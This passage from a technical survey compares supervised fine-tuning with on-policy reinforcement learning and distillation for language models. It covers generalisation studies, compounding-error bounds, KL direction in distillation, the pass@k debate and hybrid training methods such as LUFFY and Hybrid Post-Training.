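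### Later challenges to the claim

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and examined what the models got wrong. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The training prompts for Sokoban always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while some test prompts asked for numbers or letters instead. They then built a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the original words. The SFT models did about as well on this test as on the original task, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instruction.

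When every training example has the same instruction, SFT does not teach the model to make its response depend on the instruction. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with random words in each training example, the models followed new instructions much better and still did well on the original task. For harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or five cards, the training responses also had to include written reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on these tasks.

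Fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation, because PPO in the original study also trained under a single rule, yet its accuracy under the new rule rose. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. The result shows that SFT can generalise from suitable data, but producing these data required reinforcement learning.

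Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT too few responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve general reasoning benchmarks. GRPO with eight responses per prompt raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per prompt did less well, whether the responses came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the GRPO-trained model. The GRPO-trained model's responses worked better than Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better still.

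The researchers then trained a model with SFT on as many responses as GRPO had used. With about 39,000 correct responses, SFT came close to GRPO on general reasoning. It matched GRPO when they added about 98,000 incorrect responses, and outperformed it when they replaced a tenth of the data with the larger model's responses. They attribute the benefit to rare solution methods, which a larger dataset is more likely to include.

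All these responses were off-policy for the model in training, so generalisation doesn't require fresh samples from the current model. But the best datasets relied heavily on a model trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The average scores seem to reflect answer formats as well as reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model scored 1.1% after SFT on one response per prompt from Qwen3-14B, far below chance.

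The length of SFT also matters. According to *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning restores abilities lost during a long SFT stage, but rarely surpasses the best checkpoint from earlier in that stage. But PPO recovered nothing when Chu and colleagues started it from an SFT checkpoint with less than 1% accuracy under the new rule.

### Errors that compound

The classic theoretical argument for on-policy data comes from imitation learning, in which a robot or program learns to copy an expert. SFT trains a model only to continue partial texts from its dataset, so when the model makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike what it was trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely.

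Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on this effect. Suppose a response has $T$ steps, each wrong step costs 1, and the model errs on an average share $\epsilon$ of the steps when it continues the expert's partial responses. The probability that it ever leaves the expert's path is then at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, every step after the first error is also wrong, which costs at most $T$. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

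$$T\epsilon \times T = T^2 \epsilon$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 wrong steps. A model that errs at this rate until its first mistake and then gets every later step wrong would average 4.9 wrong steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to avoid the quadratic growth. The learner acts, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the correct action. The program adds these labels to the dataset and trains the learner again. If the learner eventually errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches, the extra cost is roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u = 1$, the bound in the example is 0.1 wrong steps.

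The linear bound requires an expert who can label any situation and a learner that can fit all the labels. The error rate may also be higher than under SFT, because the situations the learner reaches on its own are more varied. If an early error can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

The contrast is also weaker when a checker looks only at the final answer. A response then counts as at most one error, however many steps are wrong, so the imitation bound falls to $T\epsilon$. DAgger's bound is still $uT\epsilon$, with $u$ now at most 1, so it is lower than the imitation bound only if the expert could usually still reach the right answer after a mistake. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual argument for on-policy data also depends on learning to recover from mistakes, which a language model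 can't obviously do unless it can backtrack. A model that checks and corrects its own written reasoning has more to gain from on-policy data than one that writes a short answer.

### Can a model's own responses add information?

Swamy and colleagues also make a more general argument against on-policy training. In preference tuning, developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, then use it for reinforcement learning. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling from the policy adds no such information either, because the reward model labels the samples.

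They prove that training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it can give the same result as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Each policy defines a reward for a response, which is the log-probability the policy gives it. If the reward model can represent exactly the set of reward functions that the policies define, fitting it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood gives the same reward function as fitting the policy directly. Maximising that reward plus the policy's entropy then produces the directly fitted policy. The proof assumes that both stages find the exact optimum.

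In practice, on-policy training still did better. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise internet posts, using DPO in every run. The offline runs used the original human comparisons. For the online runs, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO used the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries, and the gap in win rates stayed at 10 to 12 points when the researchers used fewer human comparisons.

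Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Learning a simple judge takes fewer examples than learning a good writer, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best according to a simple judge. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

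The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging a response is as hard as writing one. With summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. It brought no improvement when the reward measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary. The two-word test is ambiguous because such short responses also leave almost no room for errors to compound. The test with reference summaries is more informative because the model still trained on its own responses, so their source alone wasn't enough to improve it.

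The argument that sampling adds no information applies to rewards learned from the same data. A program that runs code against tests does add information, because it can check responses that aren't in any dataset.

### Preference tuning on a model's own responses

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) argued that on-policy training helps in preference tuning, especially when the responses with the highest reward lie outside the range of the original comparisons. Swamy and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes the reward model judges unfamiliar responses better than the policy would.

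In *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), models with 3 and 9 billion parameters wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. DPO then trained the models on pairs made of the best response and one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. Across seven languages, DPO changed average benchmark scores by between −1.3 and +3.6 points. SFT on translated responses from an existing dataset lowered the scores in nearly every case, by up to 11.3 points. *CROCO* reports that the gains depended on using the model's own responses and that responses from other sources reduced them.

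The contrast with SFT is harder to interpret because SFT used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 40 times DPO's $5 \times 10^{-6}$. SFT on the best of the smaller model's own responses also lowered its scores in every language, in one case by more than 10 points, so training on its own responses didn't prevent the drop.

In one experiment, generating new responses during training worked no better than using responses from the initial model. But Swamy and colleagues found that another round of DPO on new responses helped even when all the original comparisons were between summaries from the initial model. The two experiments differ in their tasks, models and reward models, so it isn't clear when new responses are worth generating.

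### Distillation

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger one, called the teacher. The teacher can give a probability for every possible next token after any partial text, including one that the student wrote. Researchers can therefore change who writes the responses while keeping the same teacher and the same loss. If $\rho$ is the policy that writes them, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, the loss is

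$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two next-token distributions, usually the forward or the reverse KL. Distillation is off-policy if the teacher writes the responses and on-policy if the student does. On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert.

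*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for language models under the name Generalized Knowledge Distillation. In one test, the student and teacher were both copies of FLAN-T5 Large, but only the teacher had been trained with SFT on GSM8K. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student did better than the teacher, and training on the student's own responses worked best. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning is a later variant in which the teacher is a copy of the student.

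On-policy distillation takes more computation, since the student has to keep generating text and the teacher has to score it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, tested a cheaper approach that keeps the teacher's responses and multiplies each token's weight by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t) + \pi_T(y_t)}$$

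where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.1, the weight is 0.1. If they agree, it is 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning instructions | 60.2 | 81.1 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
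| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 58.0 | 83.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| The same with the new weights | 62.6 | 83.0 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 62.8 | 83.6 | 33.0 | 32.0 |

On-policy distillation did best on all four benchmarks, but the new weights nearly closed the gap on MATH-500. Like Dynamic Fine-Tuning, they reduce the influence of tokens the student gives a low probability. They don't change the partial texts that the student trains on, so part of SFT's disadvantage comes from its weights. On-policy distillation also used the teacher's next-token distributions, while SFT used only the teacher's written solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

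### Changing one factor at a time

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, independently varied the source of the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student with 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical questions, science questions and Countdown with three numbers. Each teacher had already been trained on its task. They repeated each setting three times, with 150 updates per run.

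The source made almost no difference to final accuracy. The best average over the three tasks was 72% with on-policy responses and 73% with off-policy ones. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Average accuracy was between 71% and 73% with the forward KL, for both sources and both learning rates, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse KL.

Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. The average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at $10^{-5}$, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. With the forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of this loss and reached about the same accuracy on the new task. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, off-policy training caused slightly *less* forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every comparison.

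The researchers also tested the claim that on-policy training changes fewer parameters. Off-policy training left at least as many parameters nearly unchanged as on-policy training did. At the lower learning rate, 85% to 90% of the parameters hardly changed, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher one.

### Why the reverse KL depends more on the source

At any partial text, minimising the forward KL pushes the student's logit for token $v$ by $\pi_T(v) - \pi_\theta(v)$. This is the SFT push with the teacher's distribution as the target. The reverse KL gives a push of

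$$\pi_\theta(v)\left( D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} \right)$$

The table compares the two for a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B.

| Student's probability of A | Teacher's probability of A | Push on A, forward KL | Push on A, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | +0.89 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | +0.50 | +3.45 |

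In the first row, the student rarely writes the token to which the teacher gives the higher probability. The forward KL corrects this strongly, but the reverse KL barely does. In the last row, the student often writes B, to which the teacher gives almost no probability, and the reverse KL produces a very large push. The push never exceeds 1 under the forward KL but has no upper limit under the reverse KL.

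Piskorz and colleagues prove that if the gradients of the logits are bounded, changing the source of the responses can change the average forward-KL update at most in proportion to the change in the distribution of partial texts. No such limit holds for the reverse KL. The theorem is a weak guarantee for long responses, because a student and a teacher may have few long partial texts in common.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence. The researchers created a range of sampling policies between teacher and student:

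$$\rho_\lambda(v) \propto \pi_\theta(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\, \pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the teacher, $\lambda = 1$ gives the student, and values outside this range exaggerate the difference between them. On Countdown, accuracy with the forward KL stayed above 80% over the whole range. With the reverse KL at the lower learning rate, responses close to the student's worked much better than those close to the teacher's. At the higher rate, training was unstable and sometimes collapsed.

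SFT usually uses the forward KL with responses from outside the model, whereas on-policy methods often use the reverse KL with the model's own responses. When a comparison changes both the divergence and the source of the responses, a failure caused by combining the reverse KL with unsuitable responses can be mistaken for a general advantage of on-policy data.

### Where the source did matter

On-policy responses helped the students generalise to harder problems. The researchers tested students trained on three-number Countdown puzzles on puzzles with four numbers. Students that had trained on responses closer to their own were 10% to 15% more accurate, with either direction of the KL divergence. This fits the argument about compounding errors, since a student makes more mistakes on harder puzzles and needs to continue from them. It also agrees with the direction of the result in *SFT Memorizes,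 RL Generalizes*.

The advantage didn't reliably last through further training. The researchers trained the same students on four-number puzzles with 300 updates of reinforcement learning. Students from reverse-KL distillation at the lower learning rate improved quickly, but their rewards later collapsed. The best final results came from students that had learned off-policy, with the forward KL at the lower rate or the reverse KL at the higher one. These students had solved almost none of the puzzles before reinforcement learning. So a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning after distillation can't choose a distillation method by its immediate accuracy.

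The source also affected what else the student copied. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, the student kept writing mostly in English after on-policy distillation with the reverse KL. With the other three combinations, it switched almost completely to Spanish. This is likely because the teacher continues English text in English, so training the student on its own English responses does little to make it switch.

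### Why the studies of forgetting found a larger effect

"Retaining by Doing" and "RL's Razor" reported much less forgetting with on-policy training, while Piskorz and colleagues found no such benefit. One reason is that the earlier comparisons changed the training target as well as the source of the responses. A policy gradient raises the probability of responses that the model already gives, so its target stays near the initial model. In distillation, the target is the teacher regardless of which model writes the responses, so on-policy training does not necessarily keep the student close to its starting point. The digit experiment in "RL's Razor" supports this explanation, because SFT on well-chosen fixed labels forgot less than GRPO.

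SFT on single responses also gives a noisier signal than distillation from a teacher's full distribution. If teacher and student both write "0.5" three quarters of the time and "½" otherwise, distillation leaves the student unchanged, but SFT on a response containing "½" still pushes that token's logit up by 0.75. This noise alone probably doesn't cause the forgetting, because the learning rate still had the largest effect when Piskorz and colleagues repeated their experiments with sampled tokens instead of full distributions. The sampled-token version has the same average gradient as SFT when it uses the teacher's responses and the forward KL.

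The learning rate may explain much of the remaining disagreement, since Joshi and colleagues removed most of SFT's forgetting by lowering the rate. The distillation experiments also used teachers from the same model family as the students, and these teachers' responses may disrupt the students less than an unrelated model's would.

The distillation results come from small models and short responses, so they may not extend to large reasoning models. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the teachers' responses averaged 94 to 135 tokens in the main experiments. Errors can compound more in longer responses, so the researchers also trained a Qwen2.5 student on mathematics problems with teacher responses that averaged 622 tokens. At the lower learning rate, on-policy distillation with the reverse KL gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, but the researchers ran each setting only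 once and call the advantage suggestive.

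## What can responses from outside supply that a model's own cannot?

A model that trains only on its own responses can't reinforce a correct solution until it has sampled one. If every sampled response to a prompt is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives no useful gradient. A demonstration from a person or a stronger model gives a useful gradient however unlikely the model being trained was to write it. Researchers therefore combine both kinds of response, and their methods differ in how they weight the outside responses and when they use them.

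### Prompts without a correct sample

Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.001 and the program samples eight responses. The probability that at least one of them is correct is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.008$$

Only about one group in 125 contains a success. In the other groups, GRPO and rejection sampling make no update, and REINFORCE with penalties for failures adds mostly noise. By contrast, SFT on a demonstration makes its largest updates on the tokens the model would seldom sample.

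A low pass rate can result from several uncertain steps. Suppose the only correct solution has ten decisive tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the model is certain of the rest. The pass rate is then $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If SFT raises each of the ten probabilities to 0.8, the pass rate rises to 0.107, and about 60% of groups of eight samples contain at least one correct solution. A small amount of imitation can therefore be enough to get reinforcement learning started.

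Yan, Li and colleagues observed the problem in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on an easy and a hard set of mathematics questions. On-policy reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but on the hard set the reward fell to zero. With their own method, LUFFY, which adds a solution from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 to each group, the reward rose steadily on both sets.

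Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, prove how long such a search can take. They model a solution as a path of $H$ choices with $B$ options each, with a reward only at the end. For any reinforcement learning algorithm, some problem requires at least $B^H/4$ complete paths to reach a pass rate of 50%. With two options per choice, that is 256 paths for ten choices and 262,144 for twenty. If the learner also sees parts of a correct solution, the number of paths it needs grows only as a power of $H$.

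The lower bound applies to the worst case, in which the learner starts with no information about which option is better. A pretrained model usually starts with some, and training on easier prompts can raise its pass rate on harder ones because the same parameters produce the responses to both.

### The dispute over pass@k

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

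The mathematics experiments compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against released versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming tasks and problems with images. In the study's own training run on 2,000 problems, the success rate on those problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

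Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model could solve. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and for 23 of the trained model's 25. Reduced variety in the trained model's outputs explains only part of the result, because raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap between the two models.

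A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning on its responses, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns and that current reinforcement learning doesn't. However, they compared released models trained on different data, so the models differed in more than the source of their responses.

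Whether a model "can solve" a problem depends on the number of attempts, because a softmax model gives every response some probability. If a problem's pass rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, its pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. If another problem's pass rate rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its pass@256 is still below 3%. Pass@256 therefore shows the tenfold loss much more clearly than the hundredfold gain.

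Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' solutions already lie within the base models' distributions, because the base models assign them low perplexity. But perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so one improbable step can have little effect on it. In a 1,000-token response, lowering one token's probability from 1 to 0.0001 raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The test also covered only two competition problems.

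Later results suggest that the decline in pass@k depends on how the method weights questions. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lowered pass@64, but MaxRL and CurveRL raised it using only the model's own responses. Yue and colleagues had found little difference among six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, but none of the six gives as much extra weight to rarely solved questions as MaxRL does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

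Part of the disagreement is about words. Zhao and colleagues distinguish policy reshaping, which improves behaviour within the model's reach, from effective support expansion, which makes useful behaviour reliably reachable. Raising a pass rate from one in a million to one in a hundred counts as expansion in this practical sense, even though the model always had some chance of producing the solution. They class on-policy reinforcement learning mainly as reshaping but accept that stronger guidance can turn it into expansion.

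### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

The usual way to combine the sources is to run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Demonstration tokens have a weight of 1 during SFT, and the model's own responses are weighted by their advantages during reinforcement learning. All prompts switch at the same fixed point in training, whether or not the model has learned to solve them.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems with correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Lv and colleagues later compared similar methods on the same model and added Hybrid Post-Training. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and on tests of science and general reasoning. Yan and colleagues used three of the latter tests, and Lv and colleagues used two.

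| | Mathematics, Yan and colleagues | Other tests, Yan and colleagues | Mathematics, Lv and colleagues | Other tests, Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 49.8 | 60.1 |
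| Hybrid Post-Training | – | – | 52.7 | 62.3 |

In mathematics, the sequence scored 2 to 3 points higher than the better of its two stages alone. On the other tests, it scored 12.5 and 9.5 points lower than reinforcement learning alone, so the later stage didn't make up for the effect of SFT. Joshi and colleagues' results on forgetting suggest that a lower learning rate for SFT might have narrowed this gap.

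### Outside responses in the GRPO group

LUFFY forms a group from one outside response and seven of the model's own. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If $k$ of the model's seven responses are correct, the outside response, which is always correct, gets an advantage of

$$1 - \frac{k+1}{8} = \frac{7-k}{8}$$

This is 0.875 when the model fails every time and zero when it always succeeds. LUFFY therefore phases out imitation separately for each prompt.

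LUFFY sets the outside policy's probabilities to 1, so a token's weight is its current probability times the advantage, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. These weights mainly reinforced tokens that were already likely. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but entropy collapsed and the final result was no better than with on-policy reinforcement learning.

Yan and colleagues therefore replace the probability $\pi$ in the objective with $f(\pi) = \pi/(\pi + 0.1)$. Differentiating gives the weight

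$$w = \frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi + 0.1)^2}\, A$$

(Wang and colleagues omit the factor $\pi$ from the numerator, so their weight multiplies $\nabla \pi$ instead of $\nabla \log \pi$.) The table shows the effect for an advantage of 1.

| Push on the token's logit | $\pi = 0.01$ | $\pi = 0.10$ | $\pi = 0.50$ | $\pi = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| LUFFY without reshaping | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
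| LUFFY | 0.082 | 0.225 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

The reshaped weights shift the emphasis to tokens with a probability around 0.1, though a token at 0.01 still gets only a twelfth of the weight it would get in SFT. With this change, accuracy kept improving. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tried constants of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 in its LUFFY runs and also chose 0.1.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning helped in mathematics by reducing the weight of improbable tokens, whereas LUFFY helped by restoring some of their weight. The difference may be due to the demonstrations. LUFFY used DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, which include habits the model may need to learn, such as checking earlier steps. In ordinary worked solutions, the improbable tokens often reflect only a choice of wording.

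### Hints that shrink during training

Liu and colleagues' Unified Fine-Tuning (UFT) puts the beginning of a correct solution into the prompt and lets the model write the rest. In the example with ten decisive tokens, a hint with seven of them raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.125. A group of four responses, the size UFT uses, then contains at least one success 41% of the time.

The model's own tokens get GRPO weights, and each hint token gets a weight of $\beta = 0.001$ on its log-probability. The published GRPO objective divides its weights by the length of the response, so in a 500-token response, an advantage of 1 gives each token a weight of 0.002, which is similar in size to a hint token's weight.

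The program reveals up to five sentences as hints, each with a probability that falls from 95% to 5% over the first 300 of 500 steps, and gives no hints after that. This schedule is the same for every prompt, whatever the model's accuracy. Reducing the hints gradually matters because the model has to solve the test problems without them.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, Countdown and logic puzzles and averaged the scores across these tasks. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 9.5% with UFT, 7.3% with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and 3.3% with reinforcement learning alone. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.9%, 17.3% and 32.2% in the same order. For the larger model, UFT avoided the harm done by SFT but didn't outperform reinforcement learning alone.

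The benefit came from more than better exploration. When Liu and colleagues kept the shrinking hints but removed the log-probability term, the smallest models did worse than with the sequence, and Llama-3.2-1B did worse even than with SFT alone.

### Switching according to accuracy

Hybrid Post-Training samples eight responses to each question and calculates the share $P$ that is correct. If $P$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$, it uses SFT on the demonstration, weighting all tokens equally. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning on the eight responses. With $\gamma = 0$, the setting for the Qwen models, it uses SFT only when all eight responses fail, so the demonstration provides a gradient when GRPO would have none.

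On AIME 2024, Hybrid Post-Training scored 33.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 7 points more than LUFFY (26.1%) and the sequence (25.7%). This lead is uncertain because seven points is only about two of the 30 problems, although Lv and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each. Yan and colleagues had measured 29.4% for LUFFY, which would roughly halve the lead over it. On AIME 2025, Hybrid Post-Training scored 21.9%, the sequence 21.6% and SFT alone 22.8%. The average over all six benchmarks is stronger evidence, with Hybrid Post-Training 6.2 points ahead of the sequence.

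Lv and colleagues also generated 2,048 solutions per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and an easier competition, AMC. Hybrid Post-Training had the highest pass@1024 overall, and the methods that included SFT did better than GRPO at large numbers of attempts, which fits Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. On MATH-500, Hybrid Post-Training solved 58 problems that GRPO missed and missed 15 that GRPO solved. The counts were 43 and 16 against LUFFY, a net lead of 27 problems. But the accuracies of Hybrid Post-Training and LUFFY in the main results (89.2% and 88.4%) differ by only four problems, so the counts of newly solved problems are hard to rely on.

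On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 41.9% with a threshold of $\gamma = 0$, 38.7% with 1/8 and 39.0% with 2/8. A higher threshold also replaces more of the model's useful samples with demonstrations. For a question with a pass rate of 30%, the program uses the demonstration 6% of the time with $\gamma = 0$ and 55% with 2/8. The best threshold may depend on the model, and Lv and colleagues used 2/8 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, Hybrid Post-Training averaged 18.2%, compared with 13.2% for LUFFY.

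Another test still used demonstrations only for failed questions, but replaced the plain SFT weights with LUFFY's weights for outside responses. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 41.9% to 38.1%.

### What the combinations cost

Sampling accounts for most of the computation. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, SFT took 192 GPU-hours, LUFFY 616 and the sequence 1,040. The sequence took so long partly because SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions made the model write very long responses, which took longer to sample. Hybrid Post-Training has to sample eight responses to every question, even those for which it then uses the demonstration.

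All three combined methods also need a verifier, which SFT alone does not. With $\gamma = 0$, Hybrid Post-Training withholds the demonstration if the verifier accepts even one of eight responses, so one lucky guess is enough. Such guesses do occur on hard problems. Yue and colleagues examined six AIME 2024 problems that a model trained by reinforcement learning solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for two of them they found no correct solution with sound reasoning.

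The SFT and reinforcement learning gradients can also interfere with each other. When Yan and colleagues added the SFT loss to reinforcement learning throughout training, the model averaged 40.1% in mathematics, lower than with either method alone. Hybrid Post-Training uses only one of the two losses for each question, but a batch can contain some questions trained with each loss, so both gradients still update the same parameters. Its results don't show how much of the improvement comes from less interference and how much from using demonstrations only where the model fails.

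### One algorithm for all stages

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song and colleagues extend the mixture to pretraining. They use one weighted log-likelihood loss for both fixed texts and the model's own correct responses. Prompts without a correct response still contribute nothing.

A controlled test used models with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch to solve reasoning puzzles. Solutions in the fixed data demonstrated the individual operations, and the puzzles used in reinforcement learning combined those operations in new ways. Staged training used general text, then the solutions, then reinforcement learning with MaxRL. Unified training mixed the solutions into the last part of pretraining and, in many runs, into reinforcement learning too.

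The best unified runs were more accurate than the best staged run, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Unified training also preserved general abilities better. At intermediate compute budgets, however, staged training was more accurate for the same total computation. Before reinforcement learning, the staged model did better on the basic puzzles than any unified model, so accuracy at that point did not predict the final result well.

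These results are stronger evidence for mixing the data than for using a single loss. Song and colleagues tried normalising the two losses separately and adding them with a fixed coefficient. This often did better than the single loss on one of the three puzzle tests, but the single loss did best on the other two and had no coefficient to tune.

Song and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, mixing in general text, code and mathematics as up to 5% of the tokens. Mathematics accuracy hardly changed, and the model's predictions of held-out text improved, whereas they got worse under staged training. Programming accuracy fell as the share of mixed-in data rose. But after all the models went through the same reinforcement learning on programming problems, the unified ones had higher accuracy than the staged one. Song and colleagues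 acknowledge that these experiments are small and that adapting a finished model to a new task still takes a separate stage.
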